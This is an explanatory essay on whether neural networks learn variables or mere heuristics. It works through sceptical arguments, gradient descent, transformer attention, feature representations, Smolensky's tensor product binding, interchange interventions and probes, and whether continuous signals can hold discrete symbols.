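# Do Neural Networks Learn Variables or Heuristics, and How Does the Learning Algorithm Decide?

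## The dispute and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy have argued since the 1980s about what these networks learn. Some think they memorise answers and learn a loose collection of rules of thumb. Others think they can learn something closer to what a programmer would have written, with variables, which are internal slots that can hold any value, and operations that work the same way on every value.

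Suppose a network receives the text "x = 7, y = x, what is y?" and correctly outputs 7. It could have reached this answer in at least three ways, and we can't determine which from the output alone. It may have memorized the answer because its training data included this line or one nearly identical. It may apply a rule of thumb such as "give the first number". Or it may look up y, find x, look up x and find 7.

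Other inputs distinguish the three methods. If we change the 7 to a 4, and training never included the new line, the stored answer is useless, while the other two methods both give 4. If we put an irrelevant assignment in front, "z = 2, x = 7, y = x", the first-number rule gives 2 and only the lookup still gives 7. A rule like "give the first number" is usually called a heuristic. It is right for many inputs because it relies on a pattern that holds for them but not for the whole task. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses a larger version of the puzzle. Each program has 17 lines. Sixteen of them assign a number or another variable to a letter, and the last is a query for the value of one letter, which may be up to four assignments away. Irrelevant chains of assignments are mixed in with the relevant ones to make simple pattern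 matching fail.

Philosophers have met the same problem in human speakers. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example from Gareth Evans, who in 1985 imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them would behave identically, within that language, to one who has a separate entry for each sentence. Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz, and testing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz. Only the speaker who knows the rule will, because the other has no entries for those sentences.

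Machine learning has a standard version of this test. The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples come. An in-distribution test uses new examples from that population, such as new programs with the same letters, lengths and patterns of arrangement. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training examples, such as chains of six assignments when training stopped at four. A heuristic can score very well in-distribution because the regularity it exploits still holds. Success out of distribution is better evidence of a general method, but not proof, since a broader heuristic might also cover the new inputs. It can also be hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a large language model, because its training text runs to trillions of words and word fragments.

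### The sceptical argument

The case against general reasoning in neural networks runs as follows.

1. General reasoning needs variables that combine freely, so that a rule learned on some values applies to all of them.
2. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, adjusts continuous weights to fit a set of examples.
3. A process of that sort yields only memorised answers and heuristics.
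4. So networks trained in this way lack general reasoning, however well they do on inputs that resemble their training data.

People's ability to reason with unfamiliar material supports the first premise. The psychologist Gary Marcus, the critic who has argued this longest, gave an example in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). People who are told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", will infer "frum", even though they have never seen either word before. One explanation is that the mind holds a rule, "if p then q", in which p and q can be anything.

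Walid Saba illustrates the contrast with arithmetic in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published on BLOG@CACM. He imagines two agents that evaluate 3 * (5 + 2). The first has a model of addition and multiplication and computes 21. The second searches its training data for the most similar expression and reports the answer that went with it. Only the first can handle any expression, because its operations work for any numbers. The example makes the difference clear, but it does not show that a trained network must resemble the second agent, which Saba assumes.

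Nobody disputes the second premise, which just describes the procedure. The argument depends mainly on the third, and François Chollet gives the fullest defence of it in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that a trained network is a static chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. This makes it well suited to perception, where similar inputs should usually produce similar outputs, but poorly suited to step-by-step discrete logic, such as carrying a digit in addition. He therefore expects a network trained on sums to estimate answers by interpolating between the sums in its training data.

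Chollet makes two claims, which are not equally strong. One is that for most tasks no network of reasonable size computes the right function. The other is that even where such a network exists, training may not find it, because the function is too complex or the data are inadequate. He concedes that discrete programs can be embedded in a continuous space, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. Given that concession, the main doubt is whether gradient descent ever reaches weights that implement a variable, more than whether such weights exist.

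The sceptics also differ in how strong their claims are. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, says that networks generalise within their training distribution but that their generalisations "tend to break down" outside it. Elsewhere he traces such failures to the absence of explicit variables and of operations over them. Saba says that these systems will never reason at a high level, whatever their scale, details or training data. A few counterexamples are compatible with a tendency, but finding even one network with variables would undermine a "never" that rests on their absence.

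Lunt (2025) gives a more informal version of the view in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, suggesting that a large model may contain hundreds of half-representations of the rules of logic. It might have one version of "correlation is not causation" for psychology papers and an unconnected one for software testing. Lunt offers this as intuition, and it isn't evidence, but it fairly describes what premise 3 predicts we would find inside such a model.

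Two replies recur below. The first is that brains are continuous too, since the rate and timing of a neuron's firing vary by degrees even though each spike is all-or-none, so if continuity alone ruled out variables in networks, it would also rule them out in people. The second is that the result of training depends on both the architecture and the learning algorithm, so "gradient descent yields heuristics" is too vague until we know what kind of network is being trained. Some go further and deny the third premise. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training amounts to a search for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data.

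### Units, weights and gradient descent

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit outputs a number, called its activation, and each connection has a weight. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding up the products and passing the sum through a simple fixed function. One such function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, if the incoming activations are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the activation is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7.

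A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations change with every input. A variable's value, such as x being 7, holds only for the text at hand, so the network has to carry it in its activations. Any general ability to look up such values has to be in the weights.

The architecture is the fixed plan of units and connections, including which weights are shared. In the simplest architecture, the multilayer perceptron, the units form layers and each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Without the fixed function between layers, the network would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Marcus aimed his 1998 paper at networks of this type.

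Training usually starts from random weights, which give useless outputs. A loss function measures the gap between the actual and desired outputs as a single number, and gradient descent changes the weights to reduce that number.

Take a network of three units in a row, and leave out the fixed function for simplicity. The input is 2. The first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit's activation is 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The target is 5, and if the loss is the squared difference it comes to (3 − 5)² = 4. Now raise the first weight slightly, from 0.5 to 0.51. The middle activation becomes 1.02, the output 3.06 and the loss about 3.76. The loss has fallen by nearly 24 times the amount we added to the weight, and calculus gives the exact rate at the starting point as −24. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each weight. Gradient descent applies the same formula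 to every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × rate of change of the loss

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74.

Backpropagation finds the rates for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. Nudging each weight in turn to find its rate would be impractical in a network with billions of weights. At the output, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The second weight multiplies an activation of 1, so its rate is −4 × 1 = −4. The middle unit affects the output through a weight of 3, so its rate is −4 × 3 = −12. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its rate is −12 × 2 = −24, the figure we had before. After one update of both weights, to 0.74 and 3.04, the output is about 4.5 and the loss has dropped from 4 to 0.25. Real training averages the rates over a batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands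 of times.

Nothing in the training procedure refers to rules or slots. Two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example of learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. One learner takes the example to be about the number line and offers "3,4 -> 5". Another offers "3,4 -> 3", which only shares characters with the example. Both answers are consistent with the data, so the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever inclines it towards one solution over another. Much of the dispute is about which inductive biases gradient descent has when it trains a particular architecture.

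### The transformer

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training along with the other weights. The token x has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the network gets information about position separately.

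A language model predicts the next token from the ones before it. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is 7 and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and each layer in turn computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the network that Wu and colleagues trained, the stream at each position holds 512 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

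Each layer's two main parts are a small multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time, and a set of attention heads, which can move information from one token's residual stream into another's (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). For every position, a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into proportions that sum to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become roughly 0.88 and 0.12. The head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by more learned weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are fixed after training, but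 the proportions depend on the text, so the same head can move information from different positions in different inputs.

In an ordinary computer, a variable is an address where the machine looks up a value. Griffiths and colleagues point out that attention can be seen as doing something similar, since information at one position directs the attention head to another. The transformer has therefore changed the old argument about whether neural networks learn variables.

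One can design a transformer by hand that answers the opening question by lookup. In an early layer, a head copies each letter on the left of an equals sign into the stream of the letter or digit on the right. The position of the 7 now carries the information "assigned to x", and the position of the second x carries "assigned to y". In a later layer, a head at the second x issues a query that matches "assigned to x" and copies the 7 from the matching position. Later still, a head at the y in the question issues a query that matches "assigned to y" and copies the 7 from the position of the second x. Another head then copies the 7 to the end of the text, where the network makes its prediction. The same weights would work for any letters and digits whose embeddings they can distinguish.

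The first-number rule needs only a single head at the end of the text whose scores are highest for the earliest digit. Both designs fit in the same architecture, and both answer 7 to "x = 7, y = x, what is y?"

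## What makes a representation a variable

In the lookup design, the network copies the 7 to the second x and later uses whatever value is there. Whether a design is general depends on which quantity a pattern of activity stands for and how the rest of the network uses it. The presence of a 7 among the activations isn't enough, because the first-number design also carries a 7 to the end of the text.

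A representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information which later computation uses. It is a variable if it meets three conditions:

1. It can take many values.
2. The network applies the same operation to it whatever its value.
3. Changing the value inside the network changes the output as that operation predicts.

The pattern at the second x in the lookup design meets all three conditions. It could equally hold a 4 or a 9, and the same attention head would copy either value onward. If we overwrote the 7 with a 4 halfway through the computation, the network would answer 4. Linking 7 to y for the current text is called binding, and using y to retrieve the 7 is called dereferencing.

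The first-number design also has a variable, but that variable holds the first digit in the text, which equals the value of y only in some programs. A claim that a network has a variable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what quantity the variable holds. Heuristics can use variables, and a network may have several variables without having the one it needs for its task.

A slot can also take many values without the network treating them alike. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes the input of NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk received seven letters at a time, each through its own pool of units, and each pool had one unit for every letter of the alphabet. Each pool is a slot that the designers built in. But the units for b and k have separate outgoing weights, so the architecture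 doesn't ensure that what the network learns to do with b carries over to k. This suits pronunciation, where different letters need different treatment, but it would be a poor way to copy an arbitrary value.

### Features and variables

Much recent work looks inside networks for features, such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". The guiding idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. We measure a feature's strength by scoring the activation vector against that direction, as an attention head scores a query against a key. For instance, the vector (5, 0) scores 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

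Features can affect what a network does. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began writing about the bridge. But a feature for "red" only signals that something is red, not which object is red. A red circle beside a blue square activates the same features (red, blue, circle and square) as a blue circle beside a red square.

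*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives an example in which adding feature vectors loses the relation between them. If the duck vector is (1, 0) and the capybara vector is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whichever animal is on top. One way to keep the relation is to multiply the upper animal's vector by one fixed matrix and the lower animal's vector by another before adding. Each matrix then works as a slot, and later layers can read the two slots separately. But "duck above" and "duck below" now lie along different directions, so a catalogue of features would list the duck twice, as two apparently unrelated features, and omit the fact that the same value can occupy either slot.

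It isn't obvious that a single correct catalogue exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions it does. They write a network's activation vector for an input x as

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are the feature directions and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is active. There may be far more features than dimensions, but at most K are active at once. The directions must be distinct enough for the vector to determine which features are active and how strongly. The inputs must also cover every combination of K features, in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other set of directions of the same size and sparsity reproduces the vectors exactly, and none manages with fewer active features per input. Any smaller set needs at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

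The theorem does not show that networks contain such features, and Peng and colleagues note that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the hypothesis. They therefore tested some related predictions using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 directions had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 directions. Autoencoders trained on different text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15 per cent. These results suggest that some features are much more stable than many researchers had thought.

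This is good evidence for features, but it is harder to apply to variables. The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, but a variable has only one value at a time, so x is never both 7 and 4. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A catalogue of features could list the three colours and three shapes separately, or it could memorise the nine combinations. Only the first catalogue has anything like a slot for colour, but we can't use the theorem to determine which one is right, because its condition fails when nothing is both red and blue.

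According to the essay, many features are directions, but probably not all of them. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and some represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. A circle with seven positions is closer to one slot with seven values than to seven separate signals. The essay's other example is a counter that tracks how many times an internal procedure has repeated a step. This counter would be a variable, but it would match nothing in the input or the output, so a researcher who labelled features by the texts that activate them would probably miss it. To recognise it, the researcher would have to look at how the network uses it.

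### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* had already used the demand that one operation serve every value to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. The paper compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The rule works however complicated P and Q are. The network has a node labelled "A and B" which, when active, activates a node labelled "A". The labels are for our benefit and don't affect how the network runs. This connection doesn't help the network infer C from "C and D".

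Fodor and Pylyshyn required the structure of expressions to be physically present in the machine and to cause what the machine does. They did not require the rule to be written down, since a machine can follow a rule because of how it is built. In a trained network, the rule may therefore be implicit in the weights, provided that the activations it works on have the right structure.

Their main argument rests on what they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They argue that this is because the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a single unstructured node, a person could have one without the other, just as a traveller can learn one line of a phrase book without learning the rest. Networks as they understood them have no structured representations, so they concluded that the mind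 is not such a network at the level of thoughts.

This argument does not assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts, and it does not depend on language. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

A connectionist might answer by giving the network features such as "John as agent" and "the girl as patient", where the agent loves and the patient is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that if those features are atomic, "John as agent" has no more in common with "John as patient" than with "has a handle", so a network's ability to represent one gives no reason to expect that it can represent the other. The duplicated duck has the same problem unless something in the network connects the two directions.

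In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes the dilemma that this challenge poses for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism fails as a theory of how the mind is organised. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured mental symbols, connectionism offers no alternative to the symbolic theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network can implement a symbolic machine. If training produced such a network, it would contain variables, which would refute the claim that gradient descent yields only memorised answers and heuristics. Implementation would therefore be a success for training, even though it sounds like a defeat to psychologists choosing between two theories. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma thus helps the sceptic about trained networks less than its reputation suggests, and the sceptic also needs an argument about learning, of the kind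 Marcus made.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that other connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent structure in neural networks, so structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky's proposal from the same year shows in detail how a network can represent structure.

### Binding by multiplication

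Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles with fillers. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. Each role and each filler is a vector. We bind a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid of products called the tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

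Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (5, 0). Let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). Each row of the grid belongs to one number of the filler:

- John as lover: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)
- the girl as loved: rows (0, 5) and (0, 0)
- the sum: rows (1, 5) and (2, 0)

To find out who the lover is, we unbind the lover role by multiplying each row by it, number by number, and adding the products. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. Unbinding the loved role in the same way gives (5, 0), which is the girl. If the girl loves John, the grid has rows (5, 1) and (0, 2) instead. Adding the two filler vectors without roles would have given (6, 2) in both cases.

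The procedure works for John and for any other filler, including one the network has never bound before, so it satisfies the condition that one operation serve every value. The example looks easy because the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) put each filler in its own column, as if it had a separate register, but Smolensky was interested in roles that share units.

Keep the lover role at (1, 0) and change the loved role to (0.6, 0.8). The girl as loved now has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the sum has rows (4, 4) and (2, 0). Unbinding with (1, 0) gives (4, 2), which is neither John nor the girl. It is John plus 0.6 of the girl: (1, 2) + 0.6 × (5, 0) = (4, 2). Smolensky calls this intrusion and proves that its size, relative to the correct filler, is

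(wrong role · right role) / (right role · right role)

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step. Here that is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

We can remove the leak by reading with a vector that gives 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. The vector (1, −0.75) does this, since 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Applied to the rows (4, 4) and (2, 0), it gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which recovers John exactly. Smolensky proves that such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a third makes some leakage unavoidable, and the leakage grows as more roles are added.

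Smolensky thought that networks would be as brittle as ordinary symbolic AI if they merely implemented symbolic machines. In his view, symbols describe much of what the mind processes, but the underlying operations are continuous and only approximately symbolic. The leak is an example of this approximation, since a conventional computer reading one variable would not return 60 per cent of another. A network with small leaks would approximately meet the conditions for a variable, and we would have to ask how often the leaks change its answers.

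He designed these representations by hand, so his result shows that distributed variables are possible, but not whether training produces them. In 1990 he doubted that the learning rules then available could find representations of sentences on their own. Researchers have since looked for binding circuits inside trained transformers.

### Swapping a value inside the network

To find out whether a trained network uses a variable, we can change the variable's value and see how the output changes. An interchange intervention does this by replacing an activation with one taken from another input. Suppose a network answers sums such as "x = 7, y = 2, what is x + y?", and we suspect that after layer 5, part of the vector at the end of the text holds the value of x. The test has five steps.

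1. Choose a base input, here the one above, and a source input, such as "x = 4, y = 1, what is x + y?"
2. Run the network on the source and save the suspected part of the vector.
3. Work out what the output should be if x came from the source and everything else from the base. That is 4 + 2 = 6.
4. Run the network on the base, replace the suspected part with the saved one after layer 5, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
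5. Compare the output with the prediction, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The prediction of 6 is useful because neither input produces it. The base gives 9 and the source gives 5. If the output stays at 9, the later layers don't use that part for x. If it becomes 5, we have probably moved y, or the finished answer, along with x. The choice of layer also matters, because swapping the embedding of the 7 before the first layer would be the same as changing the text.

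The value of x may not have any units to itself. It may lie along a direction that runs across many units, as the roles did in Smolensky's scheme. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, handles this by learning a rotation of the activation space and swapping only some of the rotated coordinates. Lee and colleagues write the new activation as

Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source]

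R rotates a vector, Π keeps the coordinates chosen for swapping, I − Π keeps the others, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. For example, if x lies along (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (5, 0) has a component of 3 in that direction and a source activation of (0, 5) has a component of 4. The base's component in the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is −4. The swap replaces the base's 3 with the source's 4 and keeps the base's −4, which gives 4 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (5.6, 0.8). This changes the activations of both units but leaves the component along (−0.8, 0.6) unchanged.

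An easier method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the value of x from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network follows the first-number rule and is given "z = 2, x = 7, y = x". A probe can decode the value of x perfectly at the position of the 7, because the embedding of the 7 is still in the stream. But the network answers 2, and it still answers 2 if we swap in a 4 at that position, which shows that it isn't using the value the probe decoded.

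Probe results also depend on how we describe the information. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the probes distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The network had represented the board, but relative to the current player. Even this accuracy doesn't show that later layers use the representation, and Lee and colleagues treat its formation and its use as distinct claims.

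Wattenberg and Viégas explain how a direction in a transformer could be good for predicting its behaviour but poor for controlling it. A layer might add to each word's vector a transformed copy of the previous word's vector. A probe for toxic content might find the copy and predict well from it, even though the network relies mostly on the original. Deleting the copy would then do little to make the text less toxic. This example is hypothetical, but several studies had already found that the best direction for predicting behaviour was not the best for controlling it.

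### A lookup table and a network with four slots

A complete lookup table is a hard case because its outputs are all correct. There are 100 ways to add two digits from 0 to 9. We could build a network with one internal unit for each, so that the unit for 7 and 2 fires only for that pair and makes the output 9. Like Evans's speaker with a separate entry for each sentence, it would pass every test within its range. But none of these units holds x separately from y, so we can't replace x inside the network and keep the old y. The entries are also independent, so we could change one to make 7 + 2 give 12 without affecting the other 99 sums.

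Now suppose the network first stores x and y in separate registers and then uses both to select an entry. If we swap the x register from 7 to 4, the output becomes 6, as addition predicts. This table passes the interchange test. Its registers are variables for the operation "find the entry for this pair", but not for addition, because the network gets each sum by looking up one of 100 separately stored answers. Allowing 10 as a value would require 21 new entries. So even after a network passes the swaps, we still have to check the condition about a single operation, either by examining what lies downstream of the register or by trying values for which the network can't have stored an answer. Copying a value from one place to another, by contrast, doesn't require a list of values.

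A network that can track only four variables at once is a much better candidate. Suppose each of its four slots accepts any value, the later layers treat all values alike, and swaps have the predicted effects, but a fifth assignment makes the network lose one of the others. The network still meets all three conditions, because the limit is on the number of slots, not on the values a slot can hold. A failure that occurred whenever the third slot held an 8 would be more worrying, because it would depend on the value.

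Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar distinction for people. Hardly anyone can follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they attributed this to limited memory, since people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. They argued that networks are different, because a symbolic machine can get a longer tape and keep the same program, whereas adding units to a network changes the machine itself. That objection applies to our network if its four slots are four fixed pools of units. It is weaker against a transformer, which gets another residual stream with every extra token and uses the same weights on all of them, at least up to the longest text it can handle.

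### What role is left for symbols in explaining minds

Griffiths and colleagues argue that systematic behaviour is no longer evidence that people think in symbols, because neural networks now show much of the same behaviour, including considerable success at recombining familiar parts. They state their position using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be, and the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and procedures the system actually uses.

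Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols an important place at the computational level. Grammar, logic and arithmetic describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, and we can't explain why a network behaves as it does without saying which symbolic system it approximates. But they doubt that we can infer symbols in the mechanism from behaviour that fits a symbolic system. People's behaviour doesn't fit such systems perfectly anyway. Their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgement of whether an argument is valid, as it does in language models. Griffiths and colleagues think that networks trained on symbolic tasks are likely to describe human thinking more precisely than purely symbolic models do.

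They don't claim to have shown that brains or networks lack symbols. A network might behave systematically because it implements a symbol system, and they call for more work on the mechanisms inside networks to find out.

A defender of innate symbols could draw on several points the paper concedes. Large language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the 10 to 100 million or so that a child hears, and networks trained on a child's share are much less impressive. The defender could argue that children need less data because they start with variables and operations over them, whereas networks have to build a substitute. The defender could add that human minds produced the language, code and mathematics in the training data, so a network that learns systematic behaviour from them may be inheriting a structure whose origin still needs explaining. And if the network turns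 out to have built real variables, Fodor and Pylyshyn's second alternative describes it exactly.

The point about data is the strongest of these, but it shows only that children have better inductive biases for learning language than today's networks do. Those biases might include variables, or they might consist of something else, such as the tendencies to track objects and look for causes that babies seem to have. The point about origins is weaker than it looks, since children also learn from people who already speak. But we can't learn from networks trained on human text how the first speakers managed without anyone to learn from.

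## Whether continuous signals rule out discrete symbols

According to one argument, neural networks cannot contain symbols, so there would be no need to look for them. The argument is based on the kind of numbers a network uses, so it applies regardless of the training data or how long the network is trained.

1. Symbols are discrete. In "x = 7" the value is 7 or some other digit, and nothing lies halfway between.
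2. Activations and weights are continuous. An activation can be 0.7, 0.71 or any number in between.
3. Something continuous cannot hold discrete symbols.
4. So neural networks contain no symbols, and no variables that have symbols as their values.

Believers in mental symbols already accept that symbols are discrete. *The place of time in cognition* (2020) defines the symbolic theory partly by the claim that thoughts are composed from discrete symbols according to a syntax. A network's activations are continuous in the mathematics, but only approximately continuous on the computers that run them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Conundrum*, a short blog post, points out that computers use continuous voltages to represent 0s and 1s, then use 32 or 64 bits to approximate each continuous number in a network.

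The computer is a counterexample to premise 3. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith notes in *Discreteness and Relevance* that a transistor's output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, which is why the same device can work as an amplifier or as a switch. Engineers treat it as having only two states, which works because they designed it to tolerate ordinary noise.

### Firing rates in the brain

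Premise 3 would also imply that people lack symbols. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage, but populations of neurons in the cortex often represent things by graded firing rates, according to *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain* (Webb, Rolls and colleagues, 2011). Some neurons signal without spikes. *Effects of Touch Location and Intensity on Interneurons*, a study of leeches, gives the example of bipolar cells in the retina, which pass on information from the light receptors as continuously varying voltages.

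Marcus, Fodor and Pylyshyn think that people reason with symbols, so they can't use premise 3 against networks without giving up their own view. Some philosophers do accept the conclusion for people. *Attractive and In-Discrete* (Eliasmith, 2001) describes the dynamicists, who model the mind with equations for systems that change through time. They hold that discrete symbols are inadequate for understanding cognition because the brain works continuously. Van Gelder and Port, two leading dynamicists, compared thinking to moving an arm. However finely we divide time, the arm has a position at each instant, and they thought a cognitive process likewise has a state at each instant. Eliasmith replies that this is true of every physical system, including the digital computers that dynamicists contrast with minds.

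A sceptic about networks might instead say that brains are digital. A neuron's input either passes a threshold and causes a spike or it doesn't. Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, adds that spikes have a standard shape, and that small deviations from it seem to make no difference to the neurotransmitter the neuron releases.

Spikes are all-or-none pulses, but the time between two of them can take any value, so they can carry a continuous signal. For a neuron that fires 10 times a second, Eliasmith gives an upper limit of about 5.5 bits per spike if we record spike times in steps of 5 milliseconds (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). In steps of 10 microseconds, the limit is 14.7 bits. Each halving of the step adds about one bit, so if the exact time mattered, a single spike would carry an infinite amount of information.

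Eliasmith answers that noise makes the exact time of a spike useless. Spikes pick up a few microseconds of jitter along 10 centimetres of nerve fibre. The junctions between neurons are a larger problem, since they sometimes release no transmitter when a spike arrives, and the amount varies when they do. Rieke and colleagues found that coding efficiency peaked when they measured spike times to about 0.4 milliseconds and fell with finer measurement. Real neurons seem to convey about 3 to 7 bits per spike, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 alternatives. They can still be very efficient within these limits. Frog auditory neurons, for example, reached 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum for natural sounds.

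According to Eliasmith, we can describe the brain's information processing equally well as "continuous and noisy, or discrete". *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* concludes that a noiseless analogue network could in theory compute more than any ordinary computer, but that noise removes this advantage.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that minds depend on infinite precision, but it doesn't show that brains hold symbols. To hold a symbol, a signal must have a limited number of distinguishable values and also return to one of a few states after a disturbance. A thermometer that we can read only to the nearest degree meets the first condition but not the second, because its mercury doesn't tend to settle at whole degrees. Eliasmith claims only that a discrete description can be complete, not that the neural process is itself discrete.

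### How a continuous signal stays in a discrete state

Let 0 and 1 be the two states of a signal that can take any value in between. Suppose that a chain of units carries the signal, and that each unit receives x and sends on

sigmoid(10(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A signal that starts at 0.7 becomes 0.88, then 0.98, then 0.99, while one that starts at 0.3 becomes 0.12, then 0.02, then 0.01. After a few steps, every starting value above 0.5 ends up near 0.993 and every starting value below 0.5 ends up near 0.007.

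The slope of the curve explains this. At 0.5 the slope is 2.5, so each unit multiplies a small distance from the midpoint by 2.5. At 0.993 the slope is about 0.07, so a disturbance of 0.05 shrinks to less than 0.005 at the next step.

In a chain of 100 relays that simply pass on what they receive, each relay adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. A receiver that counts anything below 0.5 as a 0 would then misread a 1 about one time in six. If each relay also applies the curve, the signal carries little more than the noise from the latest relay, and only a disturbance of about ten standard deviations of that noise would turn a 1 into a 0.

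Restoration works only when the noise is small. If the noise per relay were 0.2 instead of 0.05, more than one relay in a hundred would flip the signal, and the result after 100 relays would be little better than a coin toss. Restoration also destroys information, since signals of 0.6 and 0.9 both end up near 1. It is therefore poorly suited to transmitting a quantity like brightness, though it suits symbols.

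Three such signals have eight combinations, enough for the digits 0 to 7. A network can also produce such a signal without a sigmoid. Two units that replace negative sums with zero can compute max(0, 5x − 2) − max(0, 5x − 3), which is exactly 0 for x up to 0.4 and exactly 1 for x from 0.6 upwards.

Attention can do something similar. When a head attends to two positions, softmax gives the higher-scoring one a sigmoid(d) share of the attention, where d is the gap between the scores. The gap of 2 in the earlier example gave 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. At that point the attention is saturated, and the head in effect copies from only one position. Longer texts need larger gaps. With 1,000 lower-scoring positions, a gap of 10 gives the top position about 96 per cent of the attention, while a gap of 15 gives it 99.97 per cent.

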